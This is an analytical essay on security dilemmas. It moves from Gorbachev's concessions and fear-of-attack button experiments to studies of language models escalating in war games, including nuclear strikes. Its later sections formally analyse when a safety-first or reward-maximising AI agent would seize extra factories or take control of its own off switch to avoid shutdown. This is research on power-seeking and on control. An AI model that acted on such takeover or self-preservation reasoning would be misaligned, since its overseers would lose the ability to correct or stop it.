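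Montgomery says that states can prove their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive forces differ visibly from defensive ones and neither has the advantage. When defenders have the advantage, even greedy states tend to buy defenses, so a peaceful state must make large concessions to stand out. Gorbachev could safely make very large ones partly because the Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and no army was going to invade it whether or not it controlled Poland. He also came to think that a united Germany inside NATO would be less dangerous than one on its own, which might seek nuclear weapons.

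### Reassurance or decline

Many scholars think that the Soviet Union could not afford to continue the arms race, a case the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have made at length. Soviet growth had slowed badly by the early 1980s, and Western estimates put military spending at 15 percent or more of economic output, compared with about 6 percent in the United States. The Soviet Union also subsidized its satellites and was falling behind in computers and electronics. Jack Snyder (1988), writing while the changes were under way, attributed them to the need for economic reform and to the interests of Gorbachev's main supporters, the intelligentsia.

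If economic weakness forced the cuts, the Americans should have learned little from them about Soviet aims, as John Foster Dulles had argued in 1956. A greedy state that has run out of money also has to cut its army, and it may expand again once it recovers. Some of Bush's advisers suspected that Gorbachev wanted only a breathing space.

But decline does not by itself lead to restraint. German leaders in 1914 and Japanese leaders in 1941 also thought that time was against them, and they chose war. Nuclear weapons probably account for much of the difference, because an attack on the United States in the 1980s would have led at once to the Soviet Union's destruction. But nuclear weapons don't explain why Gorbachev gave up Eastern Europe, while Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country through years of slowing growth, built up the army and invaded Afghanistan. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg,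 1999) argues that growing trust was also part of how the Cold War ended.

Jervis gives more weight to a change in Soviet aims. He thinks the rivalry could end only after Gorbachev stopped seeing world politics as a class struggle, and he doubts that even the best diplomacy could have ended it earlier. If he is right, Gorbachev's concessions showed the Americans that Soviet aims had changed, which Gorbachev's words alone could not have done, and did not clear up a forty-year misunderstanding. Economic decline helps explain why those aims changed when they did.

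The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, after its republics declared independence. Gorbachev's policies had avoided a war with the United States, but loosening control at home and in Eastern Europe had encouraged the independence movements. A safety-first agent in his position would have acted very differently depending on whether it had to avoid invasion or the end of the Soviet state.

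## Do people and language models attack out of fear?

Small-scale experiments can test whether players attack out of fear by taking away one player's means of attack and watching whether the other still attacks. Nobody can do this with history, for example by replaying July 1914 with a Russia that had no army to see whether Germany would still have wanted a war. Experimenters can also make attacking earn nothing, so that anyone who attacks must want either protection or the other player's loss.

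### Paying to strike first

The psychologists Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi published an experiment in 2013 on whether people attack out of fear. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes it and a follow-up. Two strangers sat at separate computers, each with 1,500 yen and a button on the screen. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could not strike back. If neither pressed within a minute, both kept all their money. The game is a version of the stag hunt in which not pressing the button corresponds to waiting for the stag.

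When both players could press the button, about half of the 32 players did. When only one of the two could press, just one person in 26 did. Someone who enjoyed beating a stranger could have done it equally well in the one-button version, finishing with 1,400 yen to the stranger's 500. So spite explains very few of the attacks, and most people who pressed when both could were probably afraid that the other player would press.

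The 2017 follow-up used 176 students at Hokkaido University and smaller stakes. Each student started with 1,000 yen (about $9) and lost 500 if the other player pressed first. Nineteen percent pressed. They later recalled more worry that their opponent would press first than the other students did (5.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale), and only 5 of the 34 said they would be happier with a successful strike than with neither player pressing. People who have just taken a stranger's money may exaggerate how worried they were, so the one-button version is better evidence of fear than the questionnaire.

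The threshold formula from the arms race model helps explain why fewer people attacked when the stakes were smaller. If both players in the 2013 game try to press, each has about an even chance of being first. A player facing an attacker therefore loses 550 yen on average by pressing, compared with 1,000 by not pressing. Pressing saves 450 yen if the other player attacks and loses 100 yen if the other player does not, so it is worthwhile when the chance that the other player attacks is above 100/(100 + 450), or 18 percent.

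| | 2013 game | 2017 game |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pressing first | 100 yen | 100 yen |
| Loss if the other player presses first | 1,000 yen | 500 yen |
| Average loss if both try to press | 550 yen | 300 yen |
| Chance of attack above which pressing pays | 18% | 33% |
| Share of players who pressed | about 50% | 19% |

In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on these experiments, Simunovic calls staying passive "clearly a better choice" and the fear of attack unreasonable. That is true only if the other player is likely to stay passive too. In 2013 half of the players pressed, so a player who stayed passive could expect to lose 500 yen, while one who pressed could expect to lose only 325. The fear of attack was accurate in that experiment because so many players shared it. In 2017 the attackers were mistaken on average, since pressing cost them about 139 yen each and staying passive would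 have cost about 97.

The comparison between the two years is rough. Another 132 people played the 2013 game with the same stakes, and about 30 percent of them pressed, so the original figure of one-half may be partly due to a small sample. In 2017, 30 percent of men and 5 percent of women pressed, though the earlier experiments had found no significant difference between the sexes. The researchers had not expected this gap and could only guess at the reason. They recommend varying the damage within a single experiment, which would be a much better test of whether larger losses cause more attacks.

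How a safety-first agent would play the 2013 game depends on the outcome it wants to avoid. If it wants to avoid finishing with less than 1,000 yen, it will press at the slightest chance that the other player might, because the 100 yen it loses by pressing doesn't matter to it. But an agent that wants to avoid finishing with less than the full 1,500 yen won't press even if it thinks an attack is likely, because pressing guarantees that loss.

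### Longer games and groups

The button game lasts a minute, and almost everyone who pressed did so within the first second, whereas real rivals have years to build up trust and possessions. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let two players accumulate earnings over many rounds, and in any round either player could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, had much poorer prospects afterward and could never deactivate the attacker. They compared four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of spite and from trust, and found no pure spite. Each quiet round gives the players more to lose, so a player who still distrusts the other has a growing reason to strike, although fewer rounds of future earnings remain to protect.

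Wars usually involve groups, and people might attack outsiders simply because they are outsiders. To test this, the 2017 experiment sorted students into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. The students felt slightly closer to those who shared their taste, but the share who attacked was 19.3 percent whether the target belonged to their own group or the other one.

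An actual threat has a much larger effect on aggression than a label does. *What Makes People Go to War?* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2015) found that people were willing to harm another group to protect their own, both in response to an attack and before one had happened. When the experimenters removed the threat from the other group, aggression fell to the point of "full peace."

These experiments show that fear can be enough to make people attack, but not how much of the world's fighting comes from fear, because the experimenters removed most other reasons to attack. Mifune and colleagues connect the one-button result to a debate in Japan over Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war. Supporters of Article 9 think that a country without the means to attack frightens nobody, while opponents think it tempts aggressors. The one-button result supports the first view only if Japan's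 neighbors have nothing to gain from attacking it, since attackers in the laboratory could not keep what they destroyed.

The button game also gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first. If the victim could still press the button after an attack, as a country with a second-strike capability can, fear should cause far fewer attacks.

### Does it help to see the other side's view?

The political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments with members of the public in the United States and China. They found signs of security dilemma thinking in both countries. They also tested whether imagining the other side's fear could help people overcome the blindness that Butterfield described. Taking the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had hoped, and it could backfire.

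This result is understandable. An American who thinks hard about how China's government sees Taiwan may conclude that it is frightened or that it wants the island very badly, and only the first conclusion gives a reason to relax. A survey of the public doesn't show what a foreign minister would do with better information and more to lose. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that empathy alone would end many spirals.

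### Language models in the same dilemma

Since 2024, researchers have had language models play the role of governments. In an early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made military or foreign policy decisions for imaginary nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, reports that all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks.

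*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a setup much closer to the laboratory games. In each round, two copies of a model chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The models knew how the outcomes ranked but saw no numerical payoffs. Attacking a passive opponent was best, followed by peace, then both sides attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing was worst. Four models played 80 games in each of four versions.

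| Version of the game | Games that ended in war, all models | Games that ended in war, Anthropic's Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 0% |
| Three players | 81% | 30% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% | 0% |

When the models did not know how long the game would last, they nearly always either attacked at once or kept the peace to the end. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, before the attackers had seen the other player do anything, so fear did not build up gradually as it does in a spiral. Messages helped, as Baliga and Sjöström's work on talk in arms races would suggest. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance, to remove the fear of surprise. But in another, a player answered a peaceful proposal by announcing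 that it was attacking now.

Some of the private reasons the models wrote down look like fear. GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff" and called this the maximin choice, the one whose worst result is least bad. A safety-first agent trying to avoid being attacked while passive would reason the same way. But attacking a passive opponent was also the best outcome in the game, so a greedy player and a frightened one would both attack. In the three-player version, GPT-5 gave both reasons in one sentence, writing that attacking brought the best outcome if the others did nothing and avoided the worst otherwise.

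Chupilkin also sorted the reasons by type. In the basic version, 28 percent of the entries were about precaution or preemption, and 51 percent were about cooperating while the end of the game was unknown. These percentages are weak evidence of why models attacked, because about 84 percent of all the entries came from the 28 games that stayed peaceful. A peaceful game ran for ten rounds and produced 20 entries, while a typical war produced two. There were more precautionary entries than total entries from games that ended in war, so models must often have written about the danger of attack and then held back.

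The universal war in the ten-round version follows an argument called backward induction. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players should attack. If both know this, restraint in the ninth round can't prevent an attack in the tenth, so they should attack in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. This argument appears explicitly in Gemini's output. People often cooperate for many rounds in similar games, even when they know which round is the last. Models trained on textbooks that contain the argument may follow the theory more closely than people do, so researchers should be careful about using them to test it.

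### Nuclear crises

Payne (2026) designed a more elaborate simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time, and accidents sometimes made a nuclear action more violent than the model had chosen.

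In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or beyond. In 76 percent, at least one side went as far as threatening to destroy cities. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. Nuclear threats also failed to calm the other side. After a model reached the level of a nuclear strike, its opponent backed down only 14 or 18 percent of the time (Payne gives both figures).

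The 95 percent figure sounds worse than it is. It includes every action ranked above a limited strike, and two of those are threats against cities rather than attacks. Long games also give the players many chances to reach this level. The models made about 650 decisions, and Payne counts 28 at this level that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also ended every game at this level, the total would be about 11 percent of decisions. That is still alarmingly high for nuclear weapons, but the models usually chose other actions.

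The models gave several reasons for escalating, including reputation and timing. In one game, Claude wrote that if it backed down, every rival would see that pressure could overcome its resolve. American leaders had the same worry during the Cold War. In every game between a rising and a declining power, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted. Moltke made the same kind of argument in 1914.

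Fear of an imminent attack appears most clearly in a scenario called First Strike. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing." But the scenario's instructions contained almost the same sentence, along with warnings that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Even a government that wanted only to survive would attack if it knew these claims were true, so the scenario mainly tests whether a model accepts them.

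In its First Strike game against Gemini, Claude did not fully accept the intelligence, citing "significant gaps" and the risk that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. It opened by ordering its forces back to their original positions, and went on to win. This caution is close to what Jervis would recommend to a government unsure whether it faces an attack. The game also shows that the prompt alone did not determine the result.

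### Deadlines and scoring

GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne thinks that training had taught the model to avoid escalation, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this restraint. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice.

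The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways. Two of them warned the players that their state or regime might be destroyed, while the scenarios without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts of power. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate these effects. The race for mineral deposits is the most useful case because nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 still used a nuclear weapon against Claude on the last turn, reasoning that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover." Japan's leaders also faced a deadline in 1941, but they thought their country's future was at risk, whereas GPT-5.2 was trying to avoid losing a game.

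Payne's scoring rewarded this behavior. After each turn, territory shifted toward whichever side had chosen the more violent action, by an amount that depended on how much more violent it was. A lead of five points won the game. A model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose more territory than one that stood still. The scoring explains much of the complete absence of concessions, which Payne calls puzzling and "somewhat alarming." Kennedy could give up missiles in Turkey to end the Cuban crisis because both governments wanted to avoid a war more than they wanted to win the dispute. Payne's simulation had no similar bargain that both sides could count as a success.

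Even so, the same rules did not always lead to a spiral. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario about alliances, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini had escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. Two restrained players can apparently stay restrained if neither tests the other. But GPT-5.2's restraint put it at a disadvantage against less cautious opponents, and it lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline.

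Recognizing a security dilemma led to de-escalation only some of the time. In the First Strike game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated. In a game against another copy of itself, it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but then chose several nuclear strikes because it feared what rivals would think if it backed down.

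### One question at a time

A much larger study suggests that such extreme choices are uncommon when no score is kept. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats were much more common. Together, nuclear threats and use made up from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

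Jensen and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of fear directly. They asked models the same questions with and without added sentences in which the situation endangered the state's survival and a large nuclear strike was a possible response. The added sentences raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. The increases may not be entirely due to fear, because a model might choose a nuclear option more often just because the question had mentioned one.

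The country the model was advising made a bigger difference. On average, 31 percent of answers were nuclear when the model advised North Korea, and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since a weak state may rely more heavily on nuclear threats. The model also seems to imitate how each government talks and behaves. In a sample of responses about China, a quarter mentioned the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

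GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 percent of the time, but they could only accept or refuse, so this result supports the most pessimistic kind of realism less than it first seems to. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24 and proposed cooperation with conditions each time. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to roughly the same thing when they accepted inspections. A test that leaves out conditional cooperation will make models look less willing to cooperate than they are.

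### Whose fear is it?

A model that plays a frightened president is not necessarily afraid, any more than an actor is. Payne gave the models leaders to portray as well as states to run. Gemini praised its own unpredictability while playing "Premier Beta," but that is not very surprising, because the role was written as ambitious and unpredictable. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style. GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as its strategy. The models do differ, but a style of play does not show that a model has a goal it would pursue outside the game.

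If an answer expressed a goal of the model's own, it should also stay fairly stable when the question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. On escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the prompts, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Unstable advice could be dangerous to a government that relied on it, whatever the cause, but it is weak evidence that a model has a settled wish for safety or power.

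The language of a prompt can also affect whether a model recommends an attack. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game with no risk of retaliation. Nine models decided the last round after nine rounds of rising tension, and only the language of the prompt varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, although the game was equally dangerous in both languages.

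Another problem is that language models learn from text that includes histories of the Cold War and the works of the realists. When a model writes about closing windows and lost credibility, it may be repeating what strategists have written, so its agreement with a theory is weaker evidence for that theory than it would be if the training data had not included it. The models also don't always follow realism. When asked whether a state such as Japan, Ukraine or Iran should pursue nuclear weapons, they advised against it at least 99 percent of the time, even though Mearsheimer's reasoning would often favor acquiring them.

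This evidence does not show how a model would respond to a threat to itself, which is a separate question from the theoretical arguments about why AI agents might seek power. Researchers have also tested models under the threat of replacement, and those tests are closer to that question than tests in which a model plays a president.

A better test of fear in these games would copy the Japanese experiment. A model would play against an opponent that can attack and against one that cannot, with no reward for attacking either. If it attacked only the opponent that could attack, neither greed nor spite would explain the difference. The prompt would have to avoid mentioning presidents, closing windows of opportunity and annihilation, and the experimenters would have to repeat the test many times with different wording.

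## An AI agent that maximizes its chance of avoiding a bad outcome

An AI agent can have a reason to expand even when nobody threatens it. Suppose a drug company tells an agent to deliver a batch of vaccine by the end of the year. The bad outcome is that the batch arrives late or spoiled, and success is worth 1,000 to the company. The agent has three plans. (The numbers in this example and its later variations are invented.)

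| Plan | Chance of success | Cost | Value to an agent that counts costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 99% | 0 | 990 |
| Extra checks | 99.9% | 5 | 994 |
| Extra checks, and taking over a second factory | 99.99% | 50 | 949.9 |

An agent that weighs costs chooses the extra checks, because the second factory would add only 0.9 to the expected value of success and cost another 45. A safety-first agent takes the factory, because it considers only the chance of success, which would be 99.99 percent instead of 99.9 percent. If a third factory would raise the chance to 99.999 percent, it takes that one too. It cares whether the owners want to sell only if their resistance could delay the vaccine.

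Counting costs gives only partial protection. The cost-counting agent would take the factory too if success were worth more than 50,000. The cost of 50 also has to include the harm to the factory's owners and customers, which an agent counts only if its objective includes it.

### Agents that settle for good enough

An agent can also be a satisficer, like the states in Waltz's theory, and accept a result that is good enough. With a target of 99 percent, it can stop at normal work. But all three plans meet that target, so its objective doesn't rule out the factory. Its choice depends on how it picks among acceptable plans, for example by taking the cheapest or the first one it finds. If the company sets the target at 99.95 percent to be safer, only the factory meets it.

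Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer may not remain one. An agent that always makes the best decision for a goal will, on average, do at least as well as one that sometimes settles for less. So if a satisficer can rewrite its own code, one easy way to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer work out how.

A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example. Sally the satisficer wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. On a game show, she will get 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins it, the host will offer her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so her expected prize is 8.5, below her target. If she first makes herself a maximizer, she will turn down the 9 and get 10, and her expected prize will rise to 9.

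Other readers seem right to object that a satisficer whose prospects already meet its target has no reason to change. In the vaccine example, normal work gives a 99 percent chance of success, so the agent gains nothing it cares about by rewriting itself. Armstrong's title is therefore too strong as a general claim. His argument still shows that a modest target restrains an agent only when modest methods are enough to reach it.

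A designer might instead cap what the agent can gain, so that any number of paperclips from ten up is worth 1. This removes the incentive to make a huge number of them. But an agent with this objective maximizes the probability of having at least ten, which makes it a safety-first agent. Armstrong notes that it may "obsessively count" the paperclips it has already made.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI with the goal of making at least a million paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be completely certain it has succeeded, because its sensors and memories could be wrong. So it makes more, in case it miscounted. If its goal is exactly a million, it recounts them.

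Suppose each count has a 1 percent chance of error. If three independent counts agree, the chance that all of them are wrong is one in a million. The doubt never reaches zero, and three counts made with the same faulty camera are not independent. The agent would want different cameras, better computers to check its reasoning, and perhaps guards against tampering. Bostrom's argument gives good reason to think this agent would never regard its work as finished. It gives less reason to expect a large next step, because another count might reduce the doubt more than a conquest would. But an agent that gives no weight to the resources a step uses or the harm it does has no reason to prefer the small step if the large one works slightly better.

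The wording of the objective can change what the agent does. One suggestion in the discussion of Armstrong's post was to require that the agent's expected success never fall below the target. Armstrong replied that such an agent might blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the target, since no bad news could then lower its estimate. The agent would have to keep checking the vaccine if its objective concerned the vaccine itself rather than its own estimate.

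### How long the agent has to stay safe

The vaccine task ends in December, but other tasks, such as running a power grid, have no natural end, and small risks accumulate. Suppose an agent can work only while it is running, and at each step there is a 1 percent chance that people will shut it down. Its chance of still running after t steps is 0.99^t, which is about 61 percent after 50 steps and less than 1 percent after 500.

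Suppose also that the agent could try to take control of its own off switch, with an even chance of success. If it succeeds, nobody can ever shut it down, and if it fails, it is shut down immediately. A safety-first agent whose bad outcome is being shut down within 50 steps should leave the switch alone, because complying gives it a 61 percent chance of lasting that long and the attempt gives it only 50 percent. If it has to last more than about 69 steps, it should make the attempt. If it has to last 230, even an attempt with a 10 percent chance of success is better than complying. If the bad outcome is ever being shut down, complying gives it no chance of avoiding that outcome, so any attempt that might succeed is better.

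That last conclusion depends on the risk staying at 1 percent forever. If people came to trust the agent and the risk halved at every step, the agent would have about a 98 percent chance of never being shut down. It would then make an attempt on the switch only if the attempt was more than 98 percent likely to succeed. An indefinite horizon is much less dangerous when the total risk is small.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out a similar choice for an agent that wants reward. The agent earns r at each step while it is running. It values a reward one step away at γ times the same reward now, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. People shut it down with probability p at each step, unless it takes over, which costs C and one step's reward. Then:

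value of complying = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

value of taking over = γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1 percent, complying is worth about 50 steps' reward and taking over is worth 99 minus the cost, so the agent takes over if the cost is below about 49. The same formulas give these results for other agents, in steps' reward.

| Discount factor (γ) | Shutdown risk per step (p) | Value of complying | Value of taking over, before its cost | Highest cost the agent would pay |
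|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1% | 91 | 999 | 908 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 99 | 48.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91 | 99 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.3 | 9 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.2 | 9 | would not take over even if it were free |

Whether a penalty deters the agent depends heavily on how patient it is. A penalty of 100 for taking over would easily deter the agent with a discount factor of 0.99, but not the more patient one with 0.999. Saklakov represents an aligned agent, one that shares its designers' goals, by making C so large that taking over is never worthwhile. This is a reasonable definition, but the table suggests that designers choosing an actual number could easily choose one that is too small.

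Saklakov's model also assumes that a takeover never fails. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s and otherwise leads to immediate shutdown. The agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent shutdown risk would then take over only if 99s − C was more than 50.3. Even if C was zero, the takeover would need a 51 percent chance of success, and if C was 20, it would need 71 percent.

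This agent maximizes reward, not safety. A safety-first agent that had to keep running for 100 steps would have a 37 percent chance of doing so if it complied, so it would attempt any takeover with better odds, however much reward it lost. It ignores C but is just as sensitive as the reward-maximizing agent to the chance of failure.

### The same means for different ends

So far the agent's goal has been known. Many researchers think one can predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its goal, because survival and resources help with nearly any goal. This claim is called instrumental convergence, and its best-known proponents are Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Mearsheimer gives the same reason for putting a state's survival first.

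Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They study agents that move between states and receive a reward in each, and ask what the best policy looks like for most ways of assigning the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the reasoning with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The game ends when a ghost kills Pac-Man or when he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying is the best ending in two of the six possible orders, and surviving leads to the best ending in the other four. If survival led to 99 different endings instead of two, dying would be best in one in 100 of the possible orders.

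Turner and colleagues define power as the average value an agent can get from a state across many possible goals. In one of their examples, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 per step on average, and the room is worth two-thirds because the agent can choose the better of its two states. They prove that, for most assignments of rewards, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. They also prove that moving toward the larger set of options tends to be optimal, where a set counts as larger if it contains a copy of the other with the states relabeled.

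These gains shrink quickly. With n states to choose from and the same random rewards, the average is n/(n + 1). The second state adds about 0.17, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001. An agent that lost even a little reward for each new option would soon stop adding them.

Saklakov cites Turner and colleagues' result as covering "almost all" reward functions, but they proved it only for "most." In the Pac-Man example, death is the best ending in a third of the orders. The result is also limited to agents that choose perfectly, though Turner and Tadepalli later extended it to many imperfect ones, including agents that learn by trial and error, provided that changing their goals can redirect them from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. They add that training an agent with a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward afterward.

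We know a safety-first agent's objective, so we don't need to ask what most objectives would favor. Whether shutdown serves that objective depends on which bad outcome the agent is trying to avoid. If the outcome is that people die for lack of a vaccine, being shut down is dangerous because the agent can no longer help. But if it is that people die because of the agent's own mistakes, shutting itself down may be the safest thing it can do.

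### From useful to likely

Billions of dollars would be useful to almost anyone, but few people try to become billionaires. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to distinguish whether something is useful to have from whether it is worth pursuing, which depends on what pursuing it would require, the chance of failure and the alternatives. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring more computers will only delay the delivery.

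Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If she faces a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, so she has no general tendency to take the factory. But Gallow finds three biases. When Sia has more than two options, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. She often prefers to keep her present desires. She also tends to choose paths that offer her more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues.

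An agent that prefers to have choices later may still risk its survival. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she is still alive. The roulette branch contains many more possible plans, so her desires are more likely to favor one of them. Gallow concludes that Sia is likely to play, despite a one-in-six chance of death. An agent whose goal is to stay alive would take the safe option. Gallow's argument is a good reason not to predict self-preservation when we don't know an agent's goals, but it does not apply to an agent known to have safety as its goal.

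In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies that the incentive to avoid being overruled does not depend on random desires. If a goal takes time and the agent sees human intervention only as interference, a greater chance of intervention makes success less likely. Clark concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, which is not enough to make a prediction. An agent that expects people to catch its mistakes may also want them to be able to intervene. Even a safety-first agent would value oversight if it thought its own errors were more dangerous than a mistaken shutdown.

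Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that showing power is useful to agents falls even further short of showing that they will seek it catastrophically. Agents would have to pursue power, and pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad is right that this leaves a large gap in the argument.

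He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting possible goals. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but his upbringing made him very unlikely to have them. Training may likewise make some goals much more likely than others.

The number of options also depends on how one describes them. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If that prediction is sound, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior.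 This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. A safety-first agent would ignore the number of states and enter Dreamland only if that made the bad outcome less likely.

Thorstad's evidence about actual models is weaker. Russell imagined an AI that, when told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that a language model can recognize an absurd reading of an instruction, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do late in a long task, with few acceptable ways left to succeed.

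Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent that is still running can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been shut down, so survival adds possibilities and rarely removes any. If one position offers everything another does and more in every direction, any agent that maximizes expected value and is not completely indifferent among outcomes will prefer the first and accept some small risk to get it.

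Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of such choices by power can predict what every kind of agent would choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of any one to 25 percent, leaving each of the others at about 8 percent. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally will rule out the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome will raise the chance of that outcome to 25 percent, because ruling out a different one would leave it at only about 11 percent.

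Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please." A safety-first agent fits this description exactly, although it never stops trying to improve its position. Tarsney's theorem doesn't establish which kind of power agents in general want, but this agent wants to avoid one outcome and therefore wants power that protects against the worst case.

The incompleteness matters less if an agent could get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney thinks most agents would find this tempting unless pursuing it meant giving up a great deal or they already expected a very good result without it. He does not calculate how likely an agent with random goals is to seek power, but he says that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would do so is more than enough to worry about. That is true, but a probability calculated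 from random goals might not apply to a real agent, because its developers would know something about what it wants.

One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each has complete power over the order. One person's power reduces another's only when they want different toppings and refuse to give way.

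### What keeps the search going

An agent is most likely to keep seeking more safety without limit when it gives no weight to the downsides of doing so, has a long horizon, faces dangers that more control would reduce, and provokes little resistance by taking control. The vaccine example shows what happens when one of these conditions isn't met.

Even a very small weight on costs will eventually stop the agent. Suppose it counts them at a thousandth of their real size, so that a factory costing 45 counts as 0.045. The second factory adds 0.9 to the expected value of success and the third adds 0.09, so the agent takes both. A fourth would add only 0.009, so the agent stops. Clark similarly argues that if each attempt to avoid human control has a fixed cost, further attempts stop being worthwhile once the remaining danger is small enough. This is mildly encouraging, but the agent still stops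 too late, after seizing two factories. To stop at the extra checks, it would have to count costs at more than 2 percent of their real size.

A short task limits the agent's search for security because it leaves fewer dangers to prevent and less time for a large project to help. If taking over the factory would delay the vaccine until January, the agent has no reason to do it. The limit is weaker if the objective also covers what happens after delivery, such as whether the vaccine still works in ten years.

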